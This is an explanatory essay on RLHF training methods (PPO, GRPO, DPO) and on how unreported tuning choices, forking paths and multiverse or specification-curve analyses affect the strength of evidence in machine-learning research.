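# Unreported implementation choices and the strength of evidence in RLHF research

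## Background: the RLHF pipeline and how unreported choices weaken evidence

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can recognise the better of two answers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. It is now one part of post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text from the web.

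Papers on RLHF usually report that a method raises a benchmark score or that judges prefer its answers more often. These results also depend on how the researchers rescaled the rewards, how large they allowed a single update to be, when they stopped training, and how many settings they tried before writing up. Papers often omit these choices or test only one value of each. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who has helped build several open models, writes that published results in the field are often noisy and hard to reproduce across settings, and advises readers not to treat any single result as definitive. How strongly a reported gain supports a method therefore depends partly on choices that readers may not know about.

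### The three steps of the pipeline

The standard recipe dates from InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. It starts from a base model, which only continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model on questions paired with good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but only for tokens in the answer. Even this simple step requires choices. In a conversation of several turns, a developer can train on every reply or only on the last one. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, also varies. According to Lambert, the open model OLMo 2 used a rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ for this step, and its successor Olmo 3 used a rate five to eight times as high,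 partly because its code packed several examples into each training sequence.

Next comes the reward model. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt $x$ and pick one. Write $y_c$ for the chosen answer, $y_r$ for the rejected one, and $r(x,y)$ for the score that the reward model gives. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a preference depends on the difference in scores:

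$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training minimizes $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over the collected comparisons. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Ivison and colleagues (2024) note in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that reward models trained under different settings can also have very different output ranges. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to rescale the scores before using them (normalization), and the equation above does not settle that choice.

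The last step is optimization. The language model, which the reinforcement learning literature calls a policy and writes as $\pi$, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model is only an approximation of what people want, unrestrained training drifts towards answers that score highly without being better. The objective therefore includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

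$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one gives the reward more room. (Code has to estimate the KL term from samples, and there is more than one way to do that.) The problem has an exact solution on paper:

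$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Reward and penalty appear here solely as the ratio $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has exactly the same effect as halving $\beta$. A paper that gives $\beta$ without the scale of the rewards has not told its readers how strong the penalty was. Ivison and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ with rewards they did not normalize. Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, used $\beta = 0.1$ with reward scores cut off at 20. Nobody can tell from those numbers which of the two teams held its model closer to the reference.

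### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Researchers cannot compute $\pi^*$ directly because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. Most papers approximate $\pi^*$ with one of three algorithms.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm of the first RLHF work on language models. For each token $y_t$ it needs an advantage $A_t$: how much better things turned out than expected. The expectation comes from a value model, an additional network that learns alongside the policy. PPO then maximizes the average over tokens of

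$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the version that generated the current batch of answers. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, clipping stops the update for a good token once it has become 20% more likely than it was in the old version, because raising its probability further brings no gain. The formula does not specify $\varepsilon$, the value model's starting weights, the number of passes over each batch, or whether to rescale the advantages.

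Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, drops the value model. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, scores them all, and compares each with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO gives every token of answer $i$ the same advantage and keeps PPO's clipping. The KL penalty is usually part of the loss instead of the reward. GRPO is often used with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of correctness (as in mathematics) replaces the model of human preference. The researcher still has to choose the group size, whether to divide by the standard deviation, how to average over answers of different lengths, and whether to keep the KL penalty. Lambert says many adaptations for reasoning models switch the penalty off.

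Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor freshly generated answers. Its inventors solved the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward. Write $s_{\pi}(y) = \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ for how far a model $\pi$ has shifted the log-probability of an answer away from the reference model. The reward then comes out as $\beta\,\big[s_{\pi^*}(y) + \log Z(x)\big]$. The awkward $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the language model itself:

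$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_{\pi_\theta}(y_c) - s_{\pi_\theta}(y_r)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

DPO still requires choices about $\beta$, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, and whose answers make up the pairs. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, but for some months nobody released a clearly influential model trained with the method. Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and others followed. Lambert, who worked on both of those models, writes that these breakthroughs all depended on finding a better, lower learning rate. The loss function had not changed, so someone who judged DPO by its results in the summer of 2023 would have been judging the learning rate rather than the loss function.

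### What the code has to decide

PPO has the most components of the three, so its implementations can differ in many ways. Ivison and colleagues compared their own PPO code with four other open-source implementations on eight yes-or-no points. All five rescale the advantages to zero mean and unit variance, but they differ on each of the other seven points, and no two agree on all eight. Three normalize the rewards, two start the value model from the reward model, and one adjusts $\beta$ during training. One gives a large negative reward, such as −10, to any unfinished answer that reaches the length limit, because a reward model has been trained on few such fragments and its scores for them are unpredictable. A methods section could truthfully describe any of the five as PPO without reporting these choices.

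Eight yes-or-no choices allow $2^8 = 256$ versions of the algorithm, not counting settings such as the learning rate. Many of the differences are probably harmless, but some clearly matter. In the same study, training for more than one pass over the prompts sometimes made the run collapse. Enlarging the batch of prompts from 64 to 512 cut training time from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1, and papers in this field do report gaps of that size as findings.

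Papers can leave such settings unreported or unvaried. An unreported choice affects the result but is missing from the paper, even if a reader could find it in the code. For example, according to Lambert, the InstructGPT paper does not document whether the 31,000 prompts of its reinforcement learning stage also appeared in earlier stages. An unvaried choice is reported in the paper but was tried at only one value. Xu and colleagues, for example, report that they trained DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-6}$, while they swept the batch size and reported the best result. Readers therefore cannot tell how a different $\beta$ would have changed that result.

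### Forking paths

Psychologists encountered a version of this problem before machine learning researchers did. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) had undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by The Beatles or an instrumental track, and reported that the Beatles song had made its listeners nearly a year and a half younger by date of birth. The difference was statistically significant at $p = 0.040$, meaning that if the song had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 4% of the time, which is under the conventional 5% threshold. Every number in the report was true, but the first version omitted that another group had listened to a children's song, that the experimenters had checked the results after about every ten participants with no fixed stopping point, and that they had collected about a dozen measures and adjusted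 for one of them, the age of the participant's father. Without that adjustment, $p$ was 0.33.

To measure how much such freedom matters in general, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments on data with no real effect. They let the simulated researcher make four common choices: report either of two outcome measures or their average, add ten observations per group if the first result was not significant, adjust for gender, and drop one of three conditions. Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%.

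In that simulation, a researcher runs several analyses and keeps the best. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that the same problem can arise when the researcher runs only one. If $y$ is the data and $\varphi$ is the set of choices in an analysis (whom to exclude, what to compare, what to adjust for), then a researcher who fixes $\varphi$ in advance runs the test $T(y;\varphi)$. A researcher who runs many tests and reports the best one reports $T(y;\varphi_{\text{best}}(y))$. They think the typical case lies between these two. The researcher runs one test, $T(y;\varphi(y))$, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.

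Researchers criticised on this point tend to reply that they did only one analysis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a 5% error rate is defined over all the data sets that could have turned up, including those that would have led the same honest person to another equally sensible test. Their best illustration is a pair of studies from the same psychology journal in the same year, both about behaviour across the menstrual cycle. One team compared days 6–14 with all other days, and the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Earlier work supported both choices, and both teams found significance with their own comparison.

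None of this requires cheating. Simmons and colleagues attribute the behaviour to ambiguity about the right decision and a wish for a result, and they say they have given in to it themselves. But in *False-Positive Citations* (2018) they recall that many researchers, themselves included, openly admitted to dropping measures or conditions to reach significance, and that everyone thought this wrong "the way it is wrong to jaywalk". They did not realise how much damage it did until they ran the simulations. In *People are missing the point on Wansink*, a blog post about a scandal in food research, Gelman (2018) warns against treating the whole problem as misconduct, because careful people who know they have not cheated will then conclude that their own work must be fine.

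Suppose a PPO run in an RLHF experiment becomes unstable halfway through. The researcher recalls that most codebases rescale the rewards, turns rescaling on, and the next run is smooth. The paper describes PPO with rescaled rewards and uses that single run to compare it with a rival method. If the first run had been stable, the paper would have described PPO without rescaling, and that would have seemed just as natural. The researcher wasn't searching for a favorable result, but still changed PPO in response to its results. Whether the rival method received a similar fix depends on how its first run happened to go.

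The analogy is limited because a psychologist's choices mostly concern how to analyze existing data, whereas many choices in RLHF change the trained model itself, so each alternative requires a separate training run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies both psychology papers to a closer case, studies in which AI agents are the experimental subjects. It describes many of the choices in these studies as "easy to vary, consequential for results", with no principled default, and notes that the options multiply because each prompt can be combined with any model, sampling setting and metric.

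How often does the path matter in practice? The best measurement comes from the social sciences. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the original data to at least five independent analysts per claim. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Agreement on size was much worse: only 34% landed within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect. There is no reason to expect the same percentages in RLHF. The pattern is worth remembering, though, because RLHF papers so often argue from the size of small differences. (A multiverse analysis gets at the same question with a single team, which runs the defensible combinations itself.)

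### Ten tries at a test

A small calculation shows what selection does to evidence. Suppose a team tests whether a new training method beats an old one. The test has 80% power, so it detects a real improvement 80% of the time, and it announces an improvement that is not there 5% of the time. A positive result is then

$$\frac{0.80}{0.05} = 16$$

times as likely if the improvement is real as if it is not. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) calls this number the rejection ratio and multiplies it by the prior odds to get the odds that a positive result is correct. A reader who gave the method one chance in five beforehand (odds of 1 to 4) ends up at 4 to 1, or 80%.

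Now let the team try ten versions of the method, with independent results, and report the best. Assume for simplicity that either all ten are real improvements or none is. If none is, the chance that at least one passes the test is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

If all are, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.2^{10}$, which is effectively 1. Power rises only from 0.8 to about 1 while the error rate grows eightfold to 0.40, so the ratio falls to $1/0.40 \approx 2.5$. The same reader should now give the method about a 38% chance of being useful, even though the two results look identical in the paper.

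Ten versions of a training method are rarely independent. They share a base model, a reward model and a set of test questions, so their results tend to rise and fall together. If the results were perfectly correlated, ten tries would amount to one, and the error rate and the ratio would return to 5% and 16. With one-sided tests, normally distributed statistics and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the error rate is about 25% and the ratio about 4. Correlation therefore reduces the damage considerably, but at 0.5 the evidence is still much weaker than a single try would provide. Simmons and colleagues also find in their simulations that testing two outcome measures produces more false positives when the measures are less correlated.

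Readers need to know the number of tries to correct for them, for instance by demanding a stricter threshold.

### Twenty-four settings and one benchmark

Many RLHF results come as points on a benchmark and not as tests, so a second calculation is closer to daily practice. Take 24 settings of one method, say four learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two batch sizes. Suppose that all 24 have the same true score, and that each measured score differs from it by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The highest of 24 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.95 on average. The best setting will therefore exceed the true score by

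$$1.95 \times 0.8 \approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

on average, though no setting is any better than another. A rival with the same true score that ran once, at its default settings, will seem to trail by 1.6 points. The first few tries do most of the harm: four settings already give 0.8 points, while a hundred give only 2.0.

Noise of 0.8 points is realistic. Lambert reports figures from the Olmo 3 project on how much a model's score varies between runs of the same benchmark. The standard deviation was 0.16 points on PopQA, a test of factual recall; 0.88 on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions; and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Retraining the model with a different random seed adds further variation.

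Correlation also reduces the excess here, because noise shared by all settings moves every score equally and cannot make one stand out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise in any two settings, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. It is about 1.1 points at $\rho = 0.5$ and zero at $\rho = 1$.

Gelman and Loken acknowledge that multiplicity would not be a huge problem where real differences are large and measurement error is small. The search described above would not explain away a ten-point gain, but it might account for all of a gain of one or two points.

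### Existence, comparative and general claims

How much harm selection does also depends on what a paper asserts.

An existence claim is a claim that one particular trained model behaves in a certain way. Selection does little lasting harm here, because picking the best of many runs is how people build good models. Lambert recommends trying around ten learning rates on a new base model, narrowing the range, and then running several seeds on the best few settings. He also reports that the team behind Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, went through something like thousands of experiments and evaluations before it had its final model. If the winning model had a lucky seed, it is still a better model. If it had a lucky evaluation, its score is too high, but anyone who has the model can check this by running the benchmark again on fresh questions.

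A comparative claim, that one training method gives better results than another, depends on how much each method was tuned. If both methods got 24 settings with equal noise, picking the best score inflates both results by 1.6 points on average, and the excess cancels in the comparison. If one got 24 and the other got one, only the first result is inflated. Readers therefore need the tuning budget of both methods, meaning the number of settings tried for each before reporting the best. A detailed account of the new method's tuning is of little use if the paper gives the baseline's tuning only one line. A fresh evaluation does not fully fix this. The search may have found a setting that really is better, in which case the gap will hold up on new questions but will still be between a tuned method and an untuned one.

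Selection most damages general claims, meaning claims that a method improves alignment across models, data and reasonable settings. In a variant of the earlier example, the method's real gain over the baseline varies across the 24 settings, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The measurement noise is still 0.8. The best measured gain will then be about 2.5 points, of which roughly 1 point is noise and 1.5 are real. The existence claim holds, with a real gain of 1.5 points, but the general claim is false because the method does nothing on average. Repeating the winning setting a hundred times would measure its real gain more precisely but provide no information about the other 23 settings.

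Unreported and unvaried choices weaken evidence in different ways. An unreported number of tries mainly weakens comparative claims, because readers need that number to discount the result. An unvaried choice weakens the general claim, even when no selection took place, because the claim then rests on a single setting. It can also bias a comparison if the fixed value happens to suit one method better than the other. Ivison and colleagues, for example, tried DPO at $\beta$ of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and found that 0.01 worked best. They used different models and data from Xu and colleagues, so their result does not show that the fixed value of 0.1 was a poor one for Xu and colleagues' experiments, but it does mean that a reader cannot assume it was a good one.

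## Multiverse analysis and its first use in machine learning

The simplest way to find out whether a choice matters is to vary it. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues turned this into a procedure called multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the choices behind a study and the defensible options for each, run the study under every combination, and report all the results.

They tried it on one of the two menstrual-cycle studies that Gelman and Loken had discussed, which compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. (Gelman is also a co-author of the 2016 paper.) The original team surveyed 275 women about religion, and later another 502 about religion and politics. Among single women, those in the fertile part of their cycle were less religious and leaned more towards Barack Obama than the others. Among women in relationships, those in the fertile part were more religious and leaned more towards Mitt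 Romney.

Steegen and colleagues kept the raw data and the statistical tests fixed and varied five steps in between. They used five definitions of the fertile days, three ways to estimate when a woman's next period would start, three ways to sort women into single and committed, three rules about irregular cycles, and two about women who were unsure of their dates. Where they could, they took the alternatives from the original team's other papers, which made them hard to call unreasonable. These options give $5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 270$ combinations, of which 60 are internally inconsistent, leaving 210. The first survey lacked one of the questions, so it allowed only 120 combinations.

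| Outcome | Original p-value | Versions with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first survey | 0.012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, second survey | 0.004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% of 210 |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% of 210 |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% of 210 |

If fertility had no effect, about 6 of the 120 versions for the first survey would reach significance on average, and 7 did. The other rows are harder to judge, and for those it is useful to ask which choice changes the result. For social attitudes, the result depended mostly on how women who described themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner" were classified. The original study counted them as single. Counting them as committed made the effect non-significant regardless of the other choices. The analysis also helps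 in designing the next study, since a clearer survey question would remove that choice and cut the number of versions from 210 to 70.

### The specification curve and its joint test

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who also wrote *False-Positive Psychology*, developed a method closely related to multiverse analysis. *Specification Curve* (2015) calls one complete set of choices a specification. They include a specification if it fits the theory under test, if they expect it to be statistically valid, and if it isn't redundant with another. For example, someone who needs the logarithm of a variable that can be zero might use $\log(x+1)$ or $\log(x+1.1)$, but should not count these as two options.

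Their main example is a disputed 2014 claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take such storms less seriously. They combine three rules for dropping the deadliest storms, four for dropping the costliest, two measures of femininity, two regression models, two scales for damage, six forms for the effect of the name, and three ways to adjust for the year, which gives $3 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 6 \times 3 = 1{,}728$ specifications.

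The upper panel of the plot shows the estimates in order of size, and the lower panel uses a column of dots to mark the options behind each estimate. Readers can see the range and sign of the estimates, and whether the dots for any option cluster at one end. In the hurricane data, the estimates range from one fewer death to twelve more when a hurricane has a feminine name. Most are positive, but very few are significant, and the negative ones require an unusual combination of options, such as using the logarithm of damage without adjusting for the year. The journal had printed four critical letters, whose writers each preferred a different analysis. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that it could have printed nearly 1,700 letters, each with a specification that makes the effect go away, and 37 replies, each with one that keeps it.

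Thirty-seven significant results are fewer than chance alone would produce on average. If names had no effect and each two-sided test had a 5% false positive rate, about $1{,}728 \times 0.025 \approx 43$ specifications would be significant in the predicted direction on average. The number in any one data set could be far from 43, because all the specifications use the same storms and their results tend to be correlated. A proper test has to account for that correlation.

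Simonsohn and colleagues do so by shuffling. They reassign the names to the storms at random, which leaves the deaths, damages and years intact but breaks any link between names and deaths. Then they run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and get a curve that they know arose without an effect. After repeating this $B$ times, they compare the observed curve $C_{\text{obs}}$ with the shuffled curves $C_1, \dots, C_B$:

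$$p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big[\,T(C_b) \ge T(C_{\text{obs}})\,\big].$$

Here $T$ reduces a curve to one number. *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse methods (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), lists the three usual choices: the median estimate, the share of specifications that are significant, and the average z-value (an estimate divided by its standard error). The specifications overlap in the shuffled data just as they do in the real data, so the comparison accounts for their dependence. The test keeps its 5% error rate even if some of the regressions rest on false assumptions, but it assumes that any storm could have received any name. For data without random assignment, Simonsohn and colleagues replace the shuffling with a bootstrap, another form of resampling.

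### A dispute over optimizers

Multiverse analysis reached machine learning six years after Steegen and colleagues proposed it. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, applied it to a dispute about optimizers, the rules by which a network's weights $\theta$ change during training. At each step $t$ the optimizer computes a direction $d_t$ from the gradient $g_t$ of the error and moves the weights by

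$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, d_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum adds up recent gradients, with older ones fading out. Adam, the most popular of the adaptive optimizers, also divides by the typical size of the gradient, separately for each weight:

$$d_t^{\text{SGD}} = \mu\, d_{t-1}^{\text{SGD}} + g_t, \qquad d_t^{\text{Adam}} = \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}.$$

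Here $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and its square. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by a number close to zero, and most people leave it at its default.

In 2017 Wilson and colleagues reported that SGD with momentum beat adaptive optimizers on image recognition, language modelling and parsing. Two other teams repeated the image experiment, tuned $\epsilon$ as well, and found that SGD's advantage disappeared. This is plausible from the formula, because once $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, Adam's direction is roughly $\hat m_t/\epsilon$, an average of recent gradients, which is very nearly SGD with momentum. With enough tuning of $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$, Adam can approximate SGD with momentum and should not perform much worse.

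Bell and colleagues describe both replications as proofs by existence. A single setting at which Adam does better refutes the claim that SGD is always better, but it doesn't show what happens at other settings. So they mapped the difference in test accuracy between the two optimizers over learning rates from $10^{-4}$ to 1 and values of $\epsilon$ from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-4}$. At each point they trained VGG-16, an image-recognition network, with each optimizer for 300 passes over CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images.

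### Filling in the settings nobody ran

Steegen and colleagues could run every combination of choices because each one was a quick calculation on completed survey data. Bell and colleagues could not, because learning rates are continuous and testing each combination requires training a model. They evaluated 96 combinations and used a Gaussian process to estimate the results for the rest.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown results at all settings as jointly normal random quantities, with a correlation that shrinks as two settings move apart. Suppose $\mathbf{y}$ holds the results so far. Write $K$ for the covariances among the settings already tried, $\mathbf{k}$ for their covariances with a new setting $x$, and $\Sigma$ for the noise. The prediction at $x$ and its variance are

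$$\mu(x) = \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{y}, \qquad \sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}^{\top}(K+\Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{k}.$$

Suppose there is one noiseless result $y$ and the prior variance is 1. At a new setting whose correlation with the old one is 0.9, the prediction is $0.9y$ and the variance drops to $1-0.81=0.19$. At a correlation of 0.3, the prediction is $0.3y$ and the variance is still 0.91, so the old result is of little help there.

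The variance formula does not contain $\mathbf{y}$, so for a given correlation structure, one can calculate before training anything how much a new run would reduce the uncertainty. Bell and colleagues use this to choose the next settings that would most reduce the total variance over the map.

Ordinary tuning looks for the best score instead of spreading its tries across the possible settings. They compared the two strategies on a toy problem, a classifier for breast cancer samples with two settings to tune, and gave each strategy the same starting points and 23 further tries. The search for the best score suggested one small region of good settings. Spreading the tries out showed that this region was part of a long plateau, where nearly any value of one setting worked if the other was scaled to match. Both strategies reached about the same best accuracy. A team that reports the winner of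 a tuning run may therefore have a good model without a clear idea of which settings matter.

### The winner depends on the learning rate

On the optimizer map, SGD with momentum outperformed Adam at learning rates between about 0.001 and 0.3, and Adam did better outside that range, though the estimates at the highest learning rates are much less certain. (The paper gives the upper limit as $10^{1/2}$, presumably a misprint for $10^{-1/2}$, since $10^{1/2}$ is outside the range it covers.) The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the difference between the optimizers, and $\epsilon$ for almost none. Two teams that each ran one honest comparison could have published opposite conclusions if one used a learning rate of 0.0003 and the other used 0.01.

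Bell and colleagues also tested whether the two settings interact, by comparing a Gaussian process in which their effects add up with one that allows interactions. The data were 2,635 times as probable under the additive version, so they found no sign of the role that the earlier replications gave to $\epsilon$. But they only tested $\epsilon$ up to $10^{-4}$, and Adam's update is most like SGD's when $\epsilon$ is large, so the two findings may not conflict.

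A more serious limitation is that both optimizers have the same learning rate at every point on the map. Adam divides out the size of the gradient and SGD does not, so the same $\alpha$ can produce steps of very different sizes. People who compare optimizers usually want to know which is better when each has a suitable learning rate, and a map of differences at a shared learning rate does not directly answer that. Bell and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer may matter little as long as the learning rate is appropriate. That is probably right, but it concerns each optimizer at its best point, whereas the 99% figure concerns the map. Bell and colleagues also trained only one model per optimizer at each point and covered only one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments.

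### Large batches

Their other case study concerns the "generalization gap" that several teams had reported, in which networks trained on larger batches do worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate and the batch size (from 16 to 8,192) across three networks and three data sets. Neither the learning rate nor the batch size had much to do with test accuracy on its own, but the two together did. On two of the three data sets, accuracy held up as the batch size increased, provided the learning rate increased too. Bell and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent gap once one accounts for the learning rate. Someone who compares batch sizes at one fixed learning rate could easily find a gap and attribute it to batch size.

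The evidence here is weaker than for the optimizers. Of 224 runs, 9 failed to converge, and Bell and colleagues dropped another 115 for not reaching 99% accuracy on their training data. Of the remaining 100, 22 were on the third data set, Tiny ImageNet, where no model got more than 1% of the test images right, so the map is based on 78 useful runs. The Bayes factor is also weak evidence for an interaction, and less convincing than the contour plots. The data were only about 1.7 times as probable with an interaction as without one, or 2.9 times with Tiny ImageNet left out.

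### When a multiverse misleads

Both case studies depend on which choices were included in the multiverse, and critics of the method have focused on this. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman defend the method as a way to criticise a published study, because it shows what the researchers might plausibly have done and what they would then have found. They are much more doubtful about using it to find the right answer.

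The analyses in a multiverse may not all address the same question. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications on data from political science and concluded that findings in the field were fragile. Auspurg objected that many of those specifications had no good justification. Much of the variation disappeared once she fixed a clear target and removed the models that did not suit it. Rohrer and colleagues agree with her. They argue that different questions have different answers, so the spread of results across questions is a poor measure of how uncertain any one answer is.

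People also disagree about what to include, even when they agree on the question, and the method does not settle these disagreements. Orben and Przybylski computed specification curves for three data sets on teenagers and found that digital technology had at most a small association with well-being. Twenge and colleagues disputed some of their choices, computed their own curves from the same data, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls.

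Rohrer and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of probability", a term they take from a survey of multiverse plots. If 80% of the specifications agree, that does not mean there is an 80% chance that they are right. The percentage depends on which options someone thought to list, and ten near-copies of one analysis count ten times.

Short and colleagues accept most of this in their guide and try to build it into the procedure. They distinguish between defensible and equivalent analyses, which people tend to confuse. An analysis is defensible if it could pass peer review on its own, and two analyses are equivalent if they are interchangeable for the purpose at hand. For example, a memory test can be scored by the share of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for a habit of saying yes. Both scores are defensible, but they aren't equivalent because they measure different things. Researchers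 who want to know how much a literature could vary may include both. Those who want to know whether a particular effect is robust should keep only equivalent analyses, run a separate multiverse for each question, and preregister how they chose. Short and colleagues concede that deciding what counts as equivalent is itself a judgement. Because their procedure makes that judgement visible, Orben and Twenge could use it to find where they disagree, though not to settle the disagreement.

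Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, attribute part of the problem to how multiverse results are plotted. A density plot shows how the estimates are distributed but omits the choices behind them, so readers can do little except count. A specification curve includes the choices, but even with only 144 specifications it is difficult to match an estimate to the options below it. They propose a tree that splits the results by whichever option explains most of the variation, splits each part again in the same way, and then drops the branches that explain little. For a reduced hurricane multiverse of 144 specifications, the pruned tree still accounts for 91% of the variation and shows the only combination of options that systematically gives negative estimates. This is a good answer to the illusion of probability because it directs attention to why specifications differ rather than how many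 agree. Linde and colleagues say plainly that the tree cannot show whether an option belongs in the multiverse.

### Retraining instead of reanalysing

These objections apply with different force when each specification means a new training run, as it usually does in machine learning.

The concern that different analyses may answer different questions applies fully to machine learning, and comparing optimizers at a shared learning rate $\alpha$ is an example. It is reasonable to ask which optimizer is better at the same $\alpha$ or which is better when each uses its own best $\alpha$, and the answers can differ. RLHF has the same problem with $\beta$. Because the scale of the rewards also matters, running PPO and DPO at the same $\beta$ does not hold the KL penalty equal.

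The illusion of probability is worse in machine learning, where the share of settings at which a method wins depends on the range searched. On Bell and colleagues' map, SGD wins over about 2.5 of the 4 powers of ten that the learning rate covers, or roughly 62%. If they had started at $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, and Adam had stayed ahead at the added rates, the figure would have been 42% with no change in either optimizer. The settings also don't deserve equal weight, because an engineer has good reason to prefer the learning rate that gives the better model, whereas a psychologist should not prefer an exclusion rule because it gives a larger effect. The share is therefore useful for judging how well a method tolerates imperfect tuning, but it doesn't measure how good the method is after tuning.

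In machine learning, researchers can also disagree about whether to include training runs that failed. Bell and colleagues discarded 124 of their 224 runs because they wanted to compare only models that had fitted their training data. In a comparison of RLHF methods, however, a run might collapse because a setting was poorly chosen or because the method is fragile, and dropping collapsed runs will make whichever method collapses more often look better than it is.

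Most reanalyses of a fixed data set give the same number every time, but the result of a training run changes with its random seed. Linde and colleagues include a similar case, from work on statistical models that sort texts by topic, where every specification ran three times with different seeds. For one of the studies, even the full tree explained only 58% of the variation, and they conclude that the choices had almost no influence. That seems too strong. With three runs per specification, a tree that separated every specification would explain about a third of the variation even if the choices had no effect, so at 58% the choices could still have had some influence. Separating the effect of the choices from that of the seed requires repeated runs, which Bell and colleagues did not have.

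Findings about which choices matter may also fail to transfer to new settings. In *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023) built multiverses for 211 samples from large psychology replication projects in which many laboratories followed the same protocol. The effect of a given choice was inconsistent across laboratories. If that happens when only the participants differ, it would be rash to assume that the settings that matter for one base model also matter for another.

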